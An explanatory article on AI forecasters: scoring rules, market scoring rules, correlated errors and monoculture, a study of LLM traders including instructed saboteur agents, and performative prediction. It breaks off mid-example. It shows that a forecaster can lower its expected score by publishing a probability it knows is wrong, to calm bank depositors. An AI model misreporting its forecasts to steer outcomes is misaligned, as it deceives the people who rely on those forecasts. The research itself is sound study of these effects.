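# Shared error and feedback among AI forecasters that predict one another

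## Forecasts, scores and shared error

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance that a party wins an election or an 8% chance that a bank fails before the end of the year. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades. Programs built on large language models now produce them too, about elections, prices and wars, and in 2026 the best of these programs became about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Many of these programs run on the same few commercial models. They can read one another's published forecasts, and people act on those forecasts, sometimes in ways that change whether the event happens. Together, the programs could make larger or smaller errors than they would separately. Working out which requires a way to score forecasts and a little statistics about correlated errors.

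### Scoring a forecast

One outcome rarely settles whether a forecast was good, since a 30% forecast is compatible with the event happening and with its not happening. Judges therefore score a forecaster over many questions, with a scoring rule: a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. Write q for the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the two most common rules as losses, so that lower is better:

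- Brier score: (y − q)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance loses 0.04 on the Brier score if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. On the logarithmic score, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes, because the Brier loss never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic loss grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and some authors flip the sign so that higher is better.

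Both rules are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected loss is

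p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the unpredictability of the event, which the forecaster cannot change. The second term is zero only when q equals p. The absolute loss |y − q|, a more natural-looking rule, rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects an absolute loss of 0.42, but reporting 100% cuts it to 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.30.

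The proof assumes that p stays fixed while the forecaster chooses q. If publishing q changes p, the proof fails, and a proper scoring rule can reward a false report.

### A market that works as a scoring rule

A prediction market turns a group's bets into probabilities. It sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents is read as a probability of about 70%. Some markets match buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does, but trading stalls when few people want to trade. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "market scoring rule", in which a program takes the other side of every trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) showed that this rule acts as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a plain scoring rule when there are few.

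The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps count of the contracts it has sold, u on "yes" and v on "no", and charges each trader the change in

C = b · ln(e^(u/b) + e^(v/b))

where b is a constant, fixed in advance, that determines how much money it takes to move the price. The price of "yes" at any moment is e^(u/b) / (e^(u/b) + e^(v/b)).

Let b be 100 dollars, and suppose nobody has traded yet, so that "yes" costs 50 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% buys until the price reaches 70 cents. That takes 84.7 contracts and costs 51.08 dollars, or about 60 cents each, because the price rises during the purchase. If the event happens, the trader gains 33.65 dollars; if not, the trader loses the full 51.08 dollars. Given the trader's belief, the expected profit is 8.23 dollars. Buying until the price reached 90 cents would turn that into an expected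 loss of 7.14 dollars, so the trader does best to stop at 70 cents, the price that matches the trader's belief.

The gain of 33.65 dollars equals 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.5), which is b times the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous price. The next trader gets b times the improvement over 70%, and so on. When the payments are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the operator pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. Here that is at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.31 dollars, however many people trade. Hanson (2007) describes this in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* as groups costing no more than individuals. A forecaster who sees the current price and merely agrees with it earns nothing in this market, whereas on an ordinary Brier leaderboard a copied forecast scores as well as the original.

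### AI forecasters in late 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long process of searching, delegating and estimating. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a session with one sold by FutureSearch. It gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost eight dollars, whereas a human team would have taken weeks and charged thousands.

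The usual standard for accuracy is the "superforecaster", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with unusually good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The leading system came from the British startup Cassi. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores: 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Perfect foresight would score 100 and answering 50% to everything would score 50, so systems that match superforecasters still leave a great deal unforeseen. A forecaster who always put 68.9% on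 whatever turned out to be true would also score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

The comparison relies on old human forecasts. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute bridges the gap with a statistical adjustment that, by its own account, grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast* strongly criticizes the comparison on this point, though its publisher, Good Judgment, sells human superforecasts. Live contests avoid the problem. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a Metaculus tournament in which a team of professionals led a team of bots by a margin too small to be significant. AI and the best human forecasters seem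 roughly equal on ordinary questions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, a year after de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans, though de Neufville now works with Preseen, another AI forecasting company. The evidence is thinner on conditional questions, such as what happens to the economy if a particular party wins. The specialists Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought AI was still behind the top humans on these questions.

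Traders are among the most eager users of AI forecasters. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch says that its portfolio is beating the stock market by 25%. Cassi is aimed at slower decisions with higher stakes. Its law firm, Mishcon de Reya (2025), describes a platform for boards and commanders in government, finance and critical infrastructure.

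### How many forecasters a group is worth

Cassi's system gets its forecasts from an ensemble of models, and another model weighs their reasoning. Combining forecasts is a well-established method. How much it can help depends on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together across questions, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Take N forecasters whose errors all have the same variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if errors centre on zero), and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by N and so divides its variance by N²:

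Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. To find how many independent forecasters would do as well as the correlated group, set σ²/M equal to the expression above and solve for M:

Effective number of forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.7, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones, and a hundred are also equivalent to about 1.4. Adding more forecasters never raises the effective number above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

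| Error correlation ρ | Ten forecasters count as | A hundred count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.11 |

The reason for the ceiling shows up if one splits each error into a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Private parts cancel in the average. The shared part goes through untouched. If a typical forecaster misses by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent ones misses by about 3.2, and the average of ten with ρ = 0.7 by about 8.5. Now add an eleventh forecaster, no more accurate than the rest but with unrelated errors. Given the best weights, the group's effective number jumps from 1.4 to 2.4, which no quantity of further lookalikes could achieve. (A plain average of all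 eleven reaches only 1.6, because the ten similar ones outvote the newcomer.)

The formula concerns variance, so it leaves out any constant bias. If every forecaster runs five points too high, the average does too. The measured correlation also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Suppose two forecasters put 10% and 12% on an event that then happens. Measured against the outcome, they missed by 90 and 88 points, and they would have done so even if both had judged the odds well. Surprises push everyone's raw errors in the same direction, so a correlation computed from raw errors mixes shared misjudgement with shared bad luck.

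### Common causes, copying and feedback

Correlated errors can arise in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Forecasters may make the same errors because they share an underlying model, training data or news sources. Preseen's AI gave 8.8% on the respiratory-infection question, close to FutureSearch's 7%. Both may have been near the truth, or similar models may have made a similar mistake. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5–10% slightly favors the first explanation, but humans and AIs can also be wrong in the same way. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematical questions, within the year. Alexander lists that forecast among a run of failures in which both groups underestimated AI progress. Shared model weights cannot fully explain these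 failures, because human forecasters made the same errors.

Copying can make forecasters share errors even when they are not similar. A forecaster who sees someone else's number and moves toward it adopts its error along with its information. Copying is tempting because the published number is often very good. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms. When Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the results in August, 442 entrants had done worse than the market price they were given, so most entrants would have done better by repeating it. None had beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested.

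Feedback occurs when a forecast changes the event it predicts. This is called reflexivity, and machine-learning researchers study a version of it called performative prediction. Harford remarks that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, but a forecast can also change the event without anyone intending it to. For example, a trading program that predicts a share will rise buys the share, and the buying raises the price.

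All three can operate on one question. Suppose five AI systems publish forecasts of whether depositors will run on a certain bank this month, and depositors read the average. If the average were zero, the chance of a run would be 4%. Each ten points added to the average would raise the real chance by six points, because nervous customers would withdraw their money. If the group published an average of 10%, the real chance would be 4% plus 6%, so the forecast would be exactly right.

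Three of the five systems share a base model that gives too much weight to one warning sign, and they arrive at 20%. The other two use different models and arrive at 10%. The average is 16%, and if all five published at this point, the chance of a run would be 13.6%. But the other two systems receive the first three forecasts before publishing, treat them as evidence of something missing from their own analysis, and publish 20% as well. This raises the average to 20% and the chance of a run to 16%. The shared base model and the copying produced the mistaken forecast, and depositors' response to it made it partly true. If depositors had ignored the forecasts, the chance of a run would have been 4% and the forecasters would have been 16 points off. Because depositors responded, the measured error is only four points, even though the bank is in more danger.

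An observer who sees only five matching forecasts cannot tell which mechanism is at work. Experiments could find out by giving some of the systems a different base model, hiding the systems' forecasts from one another, or keeping all forecasts secret until the month is over. Each change removes one mechanism and leaves the other two in place.

The bank example also shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for publishing a probability it knows is wrong. Suppose the depositors listen to only one forecaster. Publishing a 10% chance of a run is accurate and gives an expected Brier loss of 0.09. Publishing 0% calms the depositors and lowers the chance of a run to 4%, so the forecast is wrong but its expected loss is only 0.04.

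## The view that similar forecasters fail together

When most AI forecasters run on a few similar models, one flaw in a model can make most of the forecasts wrong at once. Averaging the forecasts does not remove an error they all share, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Researchers call such a population a monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop variety. People who use AI to forecast may also belong to the monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a single authoritative source that many people consult in private, so people who have never met could make the same mistake in their forecasts.

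Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions under ordinary conditions, even when it is more accurate than each method it replaces and every user has good reason to adopt it. A group that accepts occasional disasters in exchange for better forecasts may therefore still make worse decisions the rest of the time.

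### A better algorithm that makes both firms worse off

The theorem concerns two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They value the same qualities but cannot observe them directly. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but both firms get the same ranking from it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

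Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two almost equally useless. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ, so a higher φ means more accuracy. Let φ be 2 for the recruiters and 2.22 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the excellent candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring that candidate works out as follows:

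| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and end up with 43.9% when they could have had 44.2%.

The loss comes from cases where the firm that hires first misses the excellent candidate, who is then still available to the other firm. The algorithm makes these misses rarer, but the other firm is less likely to correct them if it uses the same algorithm. A recruiter taking a fresh look prefers the excellent candidate to the other remaining one 73.0% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list, which is the excellent candidate only 68.9% of the time.

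Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

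If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt regardless of what its rival does. But both firms would do better if they both kept their recruiters.

The proof relies on the accuracy at which a firm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own recruiter when its rival already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a recruiter, the firm would do better with its own recruiter, because of the preference for the first position. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would do better to adopt it. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good, so a firm does as well when both firms use the algorithm as when it keeps its recruiter and only its rival uses the algorithm. The preference for weaker competition implies that this is worse for the firm than when both firms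 use recruiters. Making the algorithm slightly more accurate makes adopting it the better choice but leaves most of this loss in place.

The trap can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the example above, it exists only if the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm should keep its recruiter, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The losses are also often small. With three candidates of uniformly distributed quality and normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which sharing caused a loss of about 4%. They also found ranking models in which sharing made no difference, and one case with 15 candidates in which a firm did better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

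*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited (this is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 theorem). With any number of firms and rankings, self-interested choices achieve at least half of the best possible total value, provided that candidates have non-negative value and rankings are more likely to order a pair correctly than incorrectly.

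### Who gains from a shared algorithm

The 2021 model leaves out applicants' own preferences among firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) adds these preferences and lets the number of firms grow, which strengthens the case against monoculture for employers. When firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs a high score from only one of them, and the highest of many independent scores separates strong applicants from weak ones very well, as long as extreme errors are rare enough. With many firms, almost all the jobs then go to the best applicants, whereas a shared score stays just as noisy however many firms use it.

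Applicants, by contrast, do better on average under monoculture. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one in either case. But under monoculture, anyone whose score is high enough gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favorite, while with independent scores a successful applicant may have an offer only from their ninth choice. Strong applicants with an unlucky score do worse under monoculture, because no other firm will give them a different score.

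This benefit has no obvious counterpart in forecasting, because events do not choose among forecasters. The employers' side of the argument carries over better, but a group of forecasters can pool its information before anyone acts, which the competing firms could not do. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) applies this point to hiring. If many separate algorithms contain useful independent information, a vendor can average them and sell everyone the result. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 candidates, this shared average performed best, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, now concludes with Hedden that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, partly because separate algorithms trained on overlapping data would not make independent errors. For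 forecasting, this suggests counting the independent sources of information behind a group's forecast rather than the programs that publish one.

Separate hiring models can rely on the same source of data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined four million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. The vendor used several hundred models, but they all drew on applicants' results in largely the same online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent made-up résumés to 108 large firms and found about as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce. Some of the excess at pymetrics may reflect real differences between applicants, a problem that also affects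 measurements of shared error in language models.

### Ten traders running on one model

The most direct test with language models is *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, trade in a market that used Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question, and each saw the current price before betting. Each copy started with 100 dollars and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions, so a successful copy could make larger bets later.

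The errors of honest traders had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. On many questions, all ten were right or all ten were wrong. The market favored the correct answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. Adding traders did not help:

| Traders | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
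| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

Trading brought no clear gain in accuracy, but the evidence that it reduced accuracy is weak. The 95% interval around 67.6% runs from 62.4% to 72.8%, which includes the lone copy's score. The figure is also uncertain. Begin and colleagues describe it as the result for ten honest traders, but one of their tables assigns it to nine honest traders and one saboteur. Other runs with ten honest traders gave 68.0% and 70.4%.

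Although the traders saw the price, copying probably explains little of the correlation. When Begin and colleagues had instances of a model answer separately, errors within a model family still had an average correlation of 0.68, and the correlation for Llama was 0.59.

The betting rule is a bigger problem. A trader bet only if its stated confidence in an answer exceeded the price, and it then spent a share of its wealth equal to the difference. The traders nearly always stated a confidence of 90–100%. Suppose two of them have 100 dollars each and are both 95% confident, but in opposite answers. The first buys its answer at 50 cents, spending 45 dollars and pushing the price to 68 cents. The second can now buy the other answer for 32 cents, so it spends 63 dollars and pushes the first trader's answer down to 36 cents. Although the two started with equal confidence and wealth, the answer backed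 by the last trader ends up with the higher price. A market like this could fail to improve on a single trader even if the traders' errors were much less correlated.

The choice of questions also makes shared failure more likely. TruthfulQA covers falsehoods that people often repeat, and models that learn from human writing tend to learn the same falsehoods. The test has fixed answers, some of which may have been in the training data, and none of its questions is about the future. Begin and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. The correlation of 0.70 is therefore a poor estimate for the best forecasting systems of late 2026.

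### Before and after preference training

The study's stronger evidence is about what causes the correlation. Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers after a person or another model has marked the better one in each pair. The study examines a form of preference training called direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable while keeping the model close to its earlier version.

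Some developers publish the model as it stood after each stage, so Begin and colleagues could measure errors immediately before and after preference training:

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model's correlation rose the most, but its accuracy was close to chance before preference training, so its low starting correlation may be partly noise. The Tulu results, which cover two model sizes, are more convincing.

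A little algebra connects this rise to narrower answers. Copies of one model differ only through random sampling. Let r be the probability that a copy answers a particular question correctly. Two copies that answer separately are independent once the question is fixed, so their errors can correlate only because r varies from question to question:

ρ = variance of r / [average r × (1 − average r)]

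If r is the same for every question, ρ is 0. If the model always gives the same answer to a given question, r is always 0 or 1, and ρ is 1 as long as the model gets some questions right and others wrong. Anything that makes a model more consistent therefore pushes ρ upward.

Preference training does this partly because of what raters like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to favor answers the original model already found likely, even over alternatives that are equally correct. The training objective then multiplies the advantage. When training rewards good answers and penalizes distance from the original model, the ideal result, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives, is

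new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Every answer keeps some probability, but with a weak penalty nearly all of it can go to a few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings the objective itself calls for this concentration.

Suppose a model gives the more typical of two answers 70% of the time, and the typical answer is correct on 70% of questions. A single copy is right 58% of the time, and ρ is 0.14. Now suppose training rewards the typical answer by 2τ more than the other. This multiplies the typical answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 94.5%. A single copy is now right 68% of the time, and ρ is 0.76.

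But the group has not become less accurate. A majority vote among many copies would pick the typical answer both before and after training, so it would be right 70% of the time in both cases. Adding copies now helps very little because each one does nearly as well as the whole group. The larger Tulu model may be a real example, since its accuracy rose by ten points along with its correlation. A higher ρ among copies of one model means that extra copies add less, but the group may still forecast just as well.

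The group does lose a signal of doubt. An observer can infer that the model is unsure when its copies split 70–30, but would miss that doubt if they split 95–5. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and found that on 40% of questions all ten were essentially the same, whether right or wrong. On those questions, disagreement among samples could not reveal an error. The problem also appears in tasks that call for variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have spread their choices evenly picked the same option in more than 94% of calls.

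Supervised fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers varied in meaning at each stage of training for the open model Olmo 3. In the version built for step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original variety and preference training only another 4%. In the general assistant version, the same stages removed 38% and 23%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because the reasoning version had learned from the outputs of just two other models. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so not all of the loss was harmful.

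Liu's results for Tulu 3 are harder to reconcile with those of Begin and colleagues. After preference training and a further round of reinforcement learning, Tulu gave ten matching answers on only 0.5% of questions. The results may conflict because Liu grouped free-form answers by their wording, whereas Begin and colleagues made the model choose between two options. A model can phrase an answer in ten ways while always taking the same side.

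### Debate, saboteurs and mixed groups

Begin and colleagues also had the agents debate, with each agent reading the others' answers and reasons before answering again. With nine honest agents and one instructed to argue for the wrong answer, debate reached 74.0%, compared with 67.6% for the market and 70.2% for a lone copy. So copies of one model can gain a little from one another, which again suggests that the betting rule held the market back. But debate was much more vulnerable to dishonest agents. With one honest agent and nine dishonest ones, it fell to 44.0%, while the market fell to 59.6%.

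More strangely, accuracy in markets with eight saboteurs and two honest traders rose from 55.2% to 77.2% when the saboteurs skipped every bet where the true answer was priced above 65 cents. That was higher than in any all-honest market in the study. Begin and colleagues think the high cost of overturning a consensus deterred the saboteurs. Shared error may also be part of the explanation, because a saboteur with the same misconception as the honest traders will bet against it, and so for the true answer. The rule lets saboteurs bet when the honest traders are wrong but not when they are clearly right. Real saboteurs would have to know the answer to follow this rule.

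To reduce the correlation, Begin and colleagues first varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Among ten honest traders with a range of temperatures, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.45, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.0%. Randomness makes errors less alike without adding information. Assigning the traders different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut the correlation to 0.44, and accuracy was 73.2%. The accuracy intervals overlap in both comparisons, so only the drops in correlation are reasonably clear.

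Using different model families lowered the correlation most, to 0.40 between families. From this, Begin and colleagues calculate an effective number of about 2.2 for ten agents, but they treat every pair as coming from different families. With five Llama and five Qwen agents, nearly half the pairs would share a family, so the average correlation would be about 0.49 and the effective number about 1.9.

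Even models from separate families can fail together if they read the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama on deciding how prediction-market questions had turned out. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Combining the three models improved accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas independent errors would have allowed a gain of about nine.

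## The view that forecasts which move outcomes can destabilise each other

Forecasters can go wrong together even if they share no model, data source or misconception. When people act on forecasts, each forecaster has to predict an outcome that it and all the others keep changing. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so falsify itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the modern theory of forecasts that affect outcomes back to this argument.

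### When a published forecast can still come true

In the earlier bank example, the chance of a run is 4% plus 0.6 times the published forecast. A forecast of 4% is correct if it stays private, but publishing it raises the chance to 6.4%. Correcting the published forecast to 6.4% raises the chance to 7.84%, which calls for another correction. This regress led some economists to believe that nobody could publish a correct forecast of a social event.

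Two papers from 1954 showed otherwise. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can help the leading candidate by starting a bandwagon or hurt them by creating sympathy for the underdog. In both papers, the outcome is a function R(q) of the published forecast q, and the question is whether some forecast satisfies R(q) = q, as 10% does in the bank example.

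Such a forecast must exist if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. When the forecast is a single number, a graph is enough to prove this. The graph of R lies in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal. R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because R has no jumps and stays within the square, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast at which it does so comes true. Grunberg (1986) concludes in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct version.

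The theorem does not show how to find the correct forecast. Roger Buck had read it as describing a forecaster who keeps correcting a public forecast until it accounts for the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this reading was a tempting mistake. Repeated correction converges in the bank case, but in other cases it never reaches the correct forecast, even though one exists.

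A forecaster could instead calculate the answer, but this requires knowing R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn this, and describes a 1964 farm-market model by Rothschild. In that model, prices settle down if the market is stable and the public forecast is perfect, but they never reach equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

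A correct forecast can also be undesirable. Suppose depositors are more nervous, so that the chance of a run is 4% plus 1.2 times the forecast, capped at 100%. The only correct forecast is then 100%, which makes a run certain. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

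### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Developers of machine-learning systems rarely solve for a forecast that will come true. They train a model on past data, release it, and retrain it on newer data when its accuracy drops. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out where this cycle leads if releasing the model changes the data. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey borrows the title.)

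Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results once people respond to the model θ. A model can then be the best in two senses:

- **Performatively stable:** no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
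- **Performatively optimal:** no other model has a lower loss when each model faces the data that it brings about itself.

One of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. The chance of heads is 70%, plus 0.2 percentage points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the chance exactly 75%, and its expected Brier loss is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, 83.3%, raises the chance to only 76.7%, so it is wrong by almost seven points, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.1833, because the coin has become more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to existing conditions, from steering, which changes conditions to make prediction easier. They compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict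 them even if a much better model exists.

From here on, the forecasters only learn. None of them tries to steer, and the group can still become unstable.

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data: how far the distribution moves, at most, when θ changes by one unit
- β, the smoothness of the loss: how much, at most, the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit
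- γ, the strong convexity of the loss: how sharply, at least, the loss curves upward around its minimum

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the resulting losses differ by at most βεd. When the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this difference moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times what it was. If one of them is the stable model, retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer to it. With εβ/γ at 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

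For a forecaster that predicts a single number and minimizes squared error, β and γ both equal 2 and cancel out, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. This means the outcome must move less than the forecast does. The bank meets this condition because its ε is 0.6.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a case in which retraining never settles. A model forecasts a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is below 1/2, the outcome is 1, and otherwise it is 0. When the model forecasts 0, the outcome is 1, so its developer retrains it to forecast 1. The outcome is then 0, the next model forecasts 0, and the forecasts alternate forever, each as wrong as possible. A constant forecast of 1/2 would miss by only half as much, but it is not stable, because the developer would see outcomes of 0 and retrain. In the drawing, the response jumps across the diagonal without touching it, which means that no forecast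 matches the outcome it produces.

Jumps like this occur in practice when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating change abruptly at a cutoff in their predicted chances. The paper also proves that a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is.

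The other two conditions matter even without jumps. One of the counterexamples from Perdomo and colleagues resembles a trader who profits by betting against the last price move and always takes the largest position allowed. The trader's purchases push the price up and the trader's sales push it down. However small these effects are, the trader swings between the two extreme positions for ever, because the loss function has no curvature (γ is 0) and so gives no advantage to a moderate position. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails.

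### Several forecasters on one road

Several navigation apps may forecast the travel time on the same road. When they forecast a slow trip, drivers go elsewhere and the trip becomes faster. A simple equation for this is

travel time = a − L × mean forecast

where a is a constant and L is the total influence: how far the outcome moves when all forecasters together raise their forecast by one unit. Suppose each app has an influence of 0.2, so that raising its forecast by one minute shortens the actual trip by 12 seconds. Four apps then have a total influence of 0.8, and six have 1.2.

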